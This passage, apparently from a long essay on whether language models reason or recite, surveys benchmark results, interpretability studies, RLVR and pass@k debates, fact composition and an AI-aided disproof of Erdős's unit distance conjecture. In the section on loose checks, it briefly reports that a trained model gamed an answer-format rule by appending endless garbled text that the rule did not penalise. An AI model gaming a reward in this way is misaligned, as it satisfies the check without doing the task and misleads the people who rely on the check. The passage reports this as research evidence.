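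The limit on output explains the failures only on the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models had, but a ten-disc solution takes only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at ten discs. Ordinary slips may be a better explanation for those failures. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete the 1,023 moves without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99%, it will do so about once in 29,000 attempts. Because one wrong move fails the whole solution, a small drop in accuracy per move can cause a large drop in the score. Slips would also make it less surprising that the hint didn't help, since knowing the procedure doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

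One finding does suggest recitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of river crossings beyond the smallest, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses. The puzzles also differ in other ways (a river crossing has more rules to keep track of), so this isn't conclusive. The finding resembles the chess results, in that models are less accurate on unfamiliar material even when the problem is short.

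### Problems nobody has published

Unpublished problems mostly avoid contamination. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of related to current research, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and absent from the literature. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The 50 problems range from fluid flow and biological physics to cosmology, and the team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. They turned symbolic answers into numbers to allow automatic scoring.

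The AI agents could write and run programs. They attempted the whole set once with web search and once without it:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Early in 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) found that its research-level problems were "mostly unsolved" by the models of the day, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved that problem.

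Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the contributors rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. This is hard to reconcile with recitation, because an agent that had seen the contributors' answers would have repeated the errors.

Memory also mattered a great deal. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from earlier papers, and one uses notation that a person could not interpret without looking up the source paper. Yet removing web search made little difference. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can reproduce key formulas unaided. Each agent had only one run, so gaps of a few problems mean little. GLM did better without web search mostly because, in its run with search, it made a sign error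 early in a set of linked problems and carried it through.

Some contributors used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked to the developers. Leakage seems unlikely to explain 49 out of 50, though, especially given the corrected solutions. A more serious objection is that these are "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result, and this sounds like putting new numbers into Chollet's template. But the black-string problem requires finding or remembering the right paper, rederiving its equations for a different dimension, noticing that they break down at the end points, expanding them in a series there and writing a program to solve the rest. If these steps count as interpolation, then so does much of what physicists mean by reasoning.

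A correct final answer doesn't prove that the steps leading to it were sound. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached a correct answer through written reasoning that did not support it. *PHYRD* (2026), which includes 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions of published work, also reports both missing arguments and algebra mistakes among the remaining failures. When a model gives a right answer after a bad argument, the text alone cannot show whether it remembered the answer, guessed it, or computed it in its layers without writing the computation down.

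### Inside the model

Some researchers therefore study the network's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these points for questions that call for reasoning ("What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?") and for questions that call for recall ("What is the capital city of the USA?"). Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

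$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

They could then push a model towards reasoning or recall as it ran by replacing h with h + αr, where α is positive for reasoning and negative for recall.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this direction separated the two groups of questions across subjects and languages. A question's position along it also tracked how much reasoning the question needed. In Llama 3 8B, position had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question in a mixed set required. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. Pushing Gemma 2 9B towards reasoning raised its score on the reasoning questions in the mixed set from 29.2% to 44.7%. Other gains were small. Llama went from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, and Mistral 7B did not improve on a multilingual version.

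The same method hinted at contamination. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K problems. A small push slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K. The models had probably partly memorised GSM8K.

Despite its name, the direction may partly register that a question is about maths. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, studied a similar direction in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It separated maths problems from trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy, but a simple classifier that used only the vocabulary reached 96%. Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The two groups of questions were still perfectly separable, but the direction that separated them had changed considerably (the cosine between old and new averaged 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means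 unrelated). Hong and colleagues' steering results are better evidence than the separation because they show an effect on accuracy, though strengthening a signal that a question is about maths might also help a small model.

Du and colleagues, whose tiny networks computed correct sums on the way to memorised false ones, also traced which components the networks used for recall and for reasoning. In the network that answered questions about who mentors whom, the components that solved new problems appeared to be a subset of those that produced memorised false answers. The network spread each false answer over several inputs and intermediate results rather than storing it as a single entry in a table. The addition network memorised false sums through slight shifts in units that already did arithmetic.

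However, recitation is at least partly separable from a model's other abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), by Merullo and colleagues, starts from the idea that disturbing weights used for many inputs makes predictions worse almost everywhere, while disturbing weights that store one passage matters a lot for that passage but hardly at all on average. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the components of the weights with the least average effect. Before the edit, one model continued a memorised advertisement for family records with "With historical records, you do." Afterwards it wrote "What if you could know when", which is fluent but not a quotation. A rival editing method left the model repeating the word "measure".

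After the edit, the models could still mostly reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. Their recall of facts got worse, as one would expect, but so did their arithmetic. Arithmetic in these models seems to rely partly on the kind of narrow, specialised components that hold memorised text, even though it looks like a clear case of reasoning. That would explain why models of this size can add common numbers but make mistakes with rare ones.

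Li and colleagues looked for memorisation within individual chains of thought. For each token, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and compared the probability of each with how often it followed the preceding words in the training corpus. A strong correlation suggests that the model was completing a familiar phrase. In one chain, the model miscounted a fruit in a list and wrote that it was "appearing 5" times, a phrase that is common in the corpus. Two further scores measured the influence of the question's wording and of earlier parts of the answer.

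In ordinary problems, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones. In the altered problems, which had rare numbers and unusual formats, incorrect steps scored higher. Following familiar phrases therefore helps when a problem resembles the training data and hurts when it doesn't. The immediately preceding words were the main source for 67% of wrong tokens in ordinary school maths. However, this doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of errors, because each wrong token counts towards whichever of the three sources scored highest, even if all three scored low.

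### What is left of the sceptical claim

Recall and reasoning are hard to separate because reasoning uses recalled parts. Even Chollet's improvising pupil, who works out how to solve ax + b = c, has to remember how to divide. A physicist who adapts a published calculation recalls dozens of techniques and combines them in an order that no paper gives. A better test is how far from familiar material a model can go before it fails, and how much extra thinking it needs to get there. The models of 2024 could not go far, but GPT-6 Astra can go far enough to correct specialists on their own problems.

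The strong claim is therefore wrong about the best current systems. Chollet had already changed position. Willison (2025) quotes Chollet as saying, shortly after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC puzzle test, that a system which passes it shows something that "isn't pure memorized skill". Chollet's 2024 statement also made an exception for LLMs inside a search process, and a reasoning model that tries one approach, drops it and runs a program to check the next is arguably such a process. The exception may mean that Chollet was right about LLMs on their own, but it isn't a reason to reject premise 2, because the argument for superintelligence is about whole systems. It also doesn't matter here whether reinforcement learning created the ability or drew out one that pretraining had already supplied.

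The evidence counts much less against a milder claim. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a forum essay, rejects the idea that LLMs are "just parrots" and treats crystallised and fluid intelligence as a continuum. It suggests that models may gain fluid intelligence only slowly, while most of their progress comes from more training data in the relevant areas. TheoPhysEval can't refute this, because physics has an enormous literature that the models know well. The chess results partly support it. Astra's handling of unfamiliar puzzle games is a better counterexample. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote down its own compact rules for these games.

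The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, accepts that this ability looks like a genuine advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls its robustness "THE key question" and expects the model to do best where answers can be verified. Every test in this section has verifiable answers, including whether a chess move is legal. The tests establish premise 2 for well-posed problems, at least for the strongest models, but it remains much less certain for work where nobody has yet said what would count as a solution.

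## What reinforcement learning adds to stored knowledge

Pretraining stores facts and procedures in a model's weights, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains the model to solve problems with them. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates abilities that the pretrained model lacked or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If RLVR only improves reliability, pretraining limits how well a model can reason, and the argument for near-term superintelligence is much weaker.

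### From a checked answer to a changed model

RLVR compares a batch of attempts at each problem, commonly 8 or 16, which differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), takes the distance of each score from the batch average and rescales it to give an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on that problem. A positive advantage makes every token in the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes each less likely. In the earlier example, with two successes in eight attempts, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Rare successes change the model most, since a lone success in eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.6, while each of seven successes has only about 0.4.

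All the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, whether they helped or not, so useful steps are reinforced more than useless ones only over many attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that GRPO strengthens a feature, such as a particular shortcut, if it is more common in successful attempts at a problem than in failed ones. A simpler method discards the failed attempts and trains the model to imitate its own successful ones. Without failures for comparison, the model also learns any invalid step that occurred in a successful attempt.

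RLVR strengthens whatever the check accepts, so a loose check can reinforce unwanted behaviour. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two answer-format rules on a model with 104 billion parameters. Under the looser rule, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, which the rule did not penalise.

The model also has to succeed sometimes. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a batch of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts per batch, a 1% success rate produces at least one success in about 15% of batches, and a success rate of one in 10,000 does so in about one batch in 625. The model learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because every score then equals the average. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language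 Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which RLVR extended a model's abilities only when the training problems were hard for it but still within reach.

### Checking, backtracking and "wait"

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined four habits that help a model to reason: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, received the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. The paper attributes the gap largely to habits that Qwen had before this training. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks ("8*35 is 280 which is too high"), but later it often just tried combinations until one worked.

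Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and this habit seems to follow the same pattern. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), reinforcement learning rarely introduces the word to a model that does not already use it, but can greatly increase its use in one that does. One model with 7 billion parameters came to use it two and a half times as often, while its accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. Other models improved a lot without using the word much, so its frequency is a poor measure of reasoning.

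Larger models seem to need less help developing these habits. Tang and colleagues had to design a special reward to get their 104-billion-parameter model to check its work, but a model with a trillion parameters began doing so without one. The larger model also wrote "brain fart" to flag a possible mistake and "nailed it" to approve a result. Tang and colleagues suspect these phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining text. If so, the habit of checking may come from there too.

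### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out whether RLVR creates abilities, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, meaning the same model before RLVR, and give both many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or just under 4%. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is therefore about 96%. Researchers average pass@k over the problems to score a whole test.

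Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets, but the base model's expected score rises from 5% with one attempt to about 96% with 64.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on six maths tests, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, the 32-billion-parameter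 base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, accuracy on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, produced a model that outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

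With a large k, though, lucky guesses can count as successes. The study used problems from the AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base models' rarest successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for five of the six AIME problems that they could judge clearly, so guessing can't explain most of these cases. However, a reply called *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* repeated the pass@k experiments, judging the reasoning as well as the answers, and concluded that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

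### Problems gained and problems lost

Mingjie Liu and colleagues gave another reply in their 2025 paper ProRL, arguing that earlier training runs had been too short. They reported that after prolonged training on varied tasks, a model could solve problems that its base model missed even with a great many attempts.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested the ProRL model and three others on 1,060 competition problems that were not in any of the test's known training sets. Each model had 128 attempts per problem, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

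| Trained model | Lead over its base model, 1 attempt | Lead, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models fell behind by a statistically significant margin, while the two larger ones did not fall behind measurably. Yang also reanalysed four of the model pairs that Yue and colleagues had relied on. The base model overtook the trained one in every pair, but none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The results also depend heavily on the output limit. With only 8,000 tokens per attempt, DeepScaleR's base model reached the limit in 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12%, and the base model never caught up.

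These averages hide large changes on individual problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Altogether, it never solved 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Its net loss was about 22 problems, so it must also have solved about 11 that the base model never did. On the lost problems, the trained models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, which in about half the cases was the base model's most common mistake. On one problem, a trained model found the step that leads to the right answer, wrote "Wait, perhaps another way", and returned to the wrong one.

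*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also reports that, within 256 attempts, the trained model solved some problems that the base model never had, but failed on others that the base model had solved. When the training used only the hardest problems, the model solved more problems than its base model on difficult tests, again with 256 attempts. A model whose pass@k falls may therefore still have learned to solve new problems, because it may have lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

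The losses can also be small compared with the gains in reliability. Yang trained four versions of a small maths model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. One version gained 23 points on a single attempt. With 4,096 attempts, each of the four solved only 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, out of 3,000.

Several other experiments from 2026 suggest that short training runs mainly sharpen what a model can already do. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 points in accuracy on a single attempt, but its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy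 rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest real gain in reasoning. In the trillion-parameter model of Tang and colleagues, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They conclude that RLVR first discovers new solutions and then makes the model more likely to produce them.

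Evidence from inside the models has not settled what reinforcement learning adds. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. Both could be right, since training might produce new features for some purposes without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors.

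RLVR may add more when a model can use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. That difference could easily be luck, since six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. But the effect may well be real, because *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that a trained agent stayed ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew.

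### Building new procedures from old ones

Researchers struggle to tell whether an ordinary model's new solution was already in its pretraining text. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small network on an invented language of 20 symbols, in which each rule swaps a symbol for a string or a string for a symbol. They then used RLVR to train the network to reduce a long string to a particular symbol. The harder problems took more single-rule steps than the output limit allowed, so the network could solve them only with shortcuts that combine several rules in one step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a". The pretraining text contained no such shortcuts.

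On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Early in training it mostly got better at applying single rules, and later it found shortcuts and began to reuse them. A pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved in a similar way at simplifying logic circuits. After training, it solved 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts, where before training it had rarely solved any of the 160 even in 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

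This is good evidence that RLVR can build procedures that the base model almost never produces, but pretraining had to supply the right parts. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a network on data with nearly the same proportion of string-shortening steps but fewer of them in a row, RLVR produced few shortcuts.

Other experiments disagree about how far models can combine skills:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two maths skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both.
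- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR could extend two-part problems to longer chains, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could build arithmetic expressions with structures that were absent from their training.
- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to combine skills when writing simulations of moving objects, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

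*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have no single answer, because the effect of RLVR depends on what the base model can already do. This fits the results better than either extreme. RLVR can combine skills the model already has into something new when a problem is only slightly too hard for it, but it brought little or no improvement in these experiments when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

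### Sharpening can compound

Even pure sharpening can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, it solves the problem about once in 44,000 attempts, so in a test with 1,024 attempts it would almost certainly fail every time and appear unable to solve the problem. If RLVR raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 21% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the apparently new abilities of RLVR-trained models this way.

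A 21% success rate also gives RLVR plenty to learn from. Problems that were useless for training become useful, and practising on them brings harder problems within reach. If this continues, progress depends on the supply of checkable problems and computing power, and much less on how much the pretraining text contained. If instead RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, its gains should stop once the model reliably solves the problems its base model could solve given many attempts. Further progress would require better pretraining or some other way to learn.

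Tang and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They argue that if a proof technique is absent from the pretraining text, RLVR cannot invent it. That seems too strong, since a technique is often a combination of simpler steps, and the network of Abdulsalam and colleagues learned shortcuts that its text did not contain. Their own method also shows how one round of training can feed the next. They collected the trained model's shortest correct solutions, retrained the original pretrained model on them, and then resumed RLVR. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% after the first round of RLVR to 88.1% after the retraining and 92.5% after the second round. The limit set by the first base model therefore need not bind its successors, at least in mathematics. (Some people think that RLVR produces only narrow skills that look like fluid intelligence within the topics it covers, and how far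 its gains carry over to work without automatic checks is a separate matter.)

Reliability is valuable even if RLVR never creates an ability. With a good automatic check, a user can run a base model 64 times and keep the answer that passes. Without one, the user has 64 answers and no easy way to tell which is right. Long tasks make the difference much larger, because one slip can spoil the result, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

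| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% makes it nearly eight times as likely to complete a 50-step task. The longest task it can complete half the time grows from about 13 steps to about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that progress on short tests can slow while the length of task a model can finish grows rapidly.

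Real models do not follow the formula exactly, because their accuracy can change over a long task and they sometimes fix their own mistakes by checking and backtracking. A model that makes a mistake in 5% of its steps, but notices and repairs four out of five of those errors, performs like one with 99% accuracy per step.

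## Combining known facts into new discoveries

Some discoveries can be made by combining published facts, without any new observation. The information scientist Don Swanson gave the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Medical papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and small blood vessels that constricted too readily. Different researchers, writing for a different audience, reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. Swanson found no paper suggesting that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

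If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, together they may imply a link from A to C that no one has noticed. Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, because some papers reported that it made blood less viscous and others that patients' blood was unusually viscous. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the syndrome, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

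Something similar happens in mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the problems Paul Erdős left behind. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that in some cases someone had solved the problem years earlier.

An LLM has read both of Swanson's literatures, which is why Patel expected discoveries in 2023. Premise 3 holds that knowledge and reasoning together produce more than either does alone, including discoveries of this kind. To make such a discovery, a model that has learned A–B and B–C separately must be able to infer the link from A to C, and something must lead it to try.

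### Facts learned separately

Early experiments were discouraging. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the other. A model might know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Across many pairs of celebrities and their parents, GPT-4 could name the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes the fact presented in training as ARB (A stands in relation R to B). The model must then supply A when given B and the inverse relation.

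The cause seems to be word order in the training text. Pretraining makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but does not make "Tom Cruise" more likely after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled data. When the training text contained both orders, models did about equally well in both directions, and the experiments ruled out a failure to understand inverse relations. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still struggled with reverse questions when they had to answer without thinking first.

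Joining two facts is harder still. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what researchers call a two-hop question: "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" A model has to recall that the friend is Thierry, whom the question does not mention, and then recall when Thierry was born.

Karmim and colleagues trained small models, with up to 774 million parameters, on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. A model that recalled single facts with 97% accuracy answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly, which require joining two facts. The team then added training text that joined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions not included in that text rose as high as 76% for those people but stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. The models had apparently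 learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of joining facts. This casts some doubt on premise 3, because a discovery like Swanson's joins facts that no text has joined before.

These models had to answer in a single pass through their layers, without writing anything down first. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a model that identifies Thierry halfway through has only the remaining layers in which to find the birthday. The weights that hold the birthday may be in layers it has already passed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models retrieved the bridging name correctly but often failed to use it in later layers. A chain of thought avoids this problem because once the model has written "Thierry", the name is part of its input, and the next pass starts from the first layer with a one-hop question.

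*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that after training on invented facts, larger models, including GPT-4o, were good at combining two of them with a chain of thought. Without one, they failed, although they could succeed when one of the two was a real fact they had learned earlier.

The best recent models can combine some facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. A two-hop question requires combining facts once, and a three-hop question requires it twice. If each combination succeeded at the two-hop rate, we would expect three-hop scores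 of 36% for Gemini (0.6²) and about 10% for Claude (0.31²), which are close to the measured scores.

Smaller models can hardly combine facts at all. In November 2026, in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person's birth year was the same as another's, then asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining a statement with a given year. No model reliably beat guessing, which is right one time in three, although the prompt contained every fact needed.

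Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on chain-of-thought reasoning. If a question gives the steps from one fact to the next, a model that reasons this way can usually follow them. But nobody had asked a question that led from Raynaud's syndrome to fish oil. A model that is poor at combining facts in a single pass will seldom notice such a link while doing something else, so it probably has to search for one deliberately.

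### A loop that samples pairs of ideas

Gwern Branwen's answer to Patel, the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes such a search. People's minds keep working when they are not concentrating, and occasionally make a connection to something they last thought about years ago. An LLM does nothing between prompts. As a substitute, Gwern suggests having a program draw two items at random from a store of facts and ask a model to find a non-obvious link between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Ideas that score well go back into the store, where later draws can combine them with others.

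As with the scholar who remembered everything, the difficulty is the number of pairs. A million facts form about 500 billion of them. If developing and judging one combination takes 1,000 tokens, and a cheap model costs a dollar per million tokens, each combination costs a tenth of a cent.

| Search through a million facts | Combinations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One given question against each fact | 1 million | $1,000 |
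| Every pair of facts | 500 billion | $500 million |
| Every set of three facts | 167 quadrillion | $167 trillion |

A large AI company could afford to try every pair from a store of a million facts, but not every set of three. Gwern thinks the loop can mostly do without sets of three, because if any two of the facts make an interesting pair, the loop stores the result and can combine it with the third later. A million facts is a small store, though, and trying every pair from one a hundred times larger would cost about $5 trillion. Gwern doesn't propose trying every pair, and guesses that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as the work itself, based on how much human thought seems to go on in the background.

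The second model, the critic, may be a bigger problem than the price. Suppose one pair in ten million is worth having, which makes 50,000 good pairs among the 500 billion. A critic that accepts every good pair, and wrongly accepts only one in a thousand worthless ones, would still pass about 500 million worthless pairs. Someone would have to look through 10,000 bad ideas for each good one. A program can check formal proofs in mathematics and reject almost all the wrong ones, but checking an idea in medicine may require a clinical trial.

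*LLM Daydreaming* opens by observing that LLMs had yet to produce a breakthrough. That was reasonable to write in 2025, but it stopped being true in 2026, when models produced breakthroughs without the daydreaming process the paper proposes.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture he had made about this problem (OpenAI, 2026). The case is useful because nine mathematicians traced where the proof's ingredients came from. They also published a shorter version of the proof with their comments.

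A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs, because each point inside it has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős saw that a longer distance does better. A point on the grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If we shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, we get nearly 6n pairs. Using numbers that are the sum of two squares in more and more ways, Erdős reached

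$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians agreed. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

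The proof joins several ideas that were already in print, as Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain:

- **Erdős's grid, seen as a number system.** A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi. In this system 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and such factorisations determine how many ways a number can be the sum of two squares. This is one of infinitely many systems that mathematicians call number fields.
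- **A pigeonhole argument.** Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument for a different purpose. If there are many more candidates than categories, some category must contain many candidates. Here the argument yields many numbers whose length is exactly 1.
- **Infinite towers of number fields.** Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that number fields can grow forever while a quantity that would ruin this construction stays under control. Later work showed that chosen primes can keep factorising all the way up the tower.

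Specialists in coding theory had already used such towers to build arrangements of points in high-dimensional space. What was new was to use ever larger number fields for a problem on a flat sheet. Suppose a field of size f gives N points, with N no more than C^f for some constant C, and each point has on average at least g^f others at distance 1. Then

$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,N g^f \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,N^{\,1+\delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\log g}{\log C}$$

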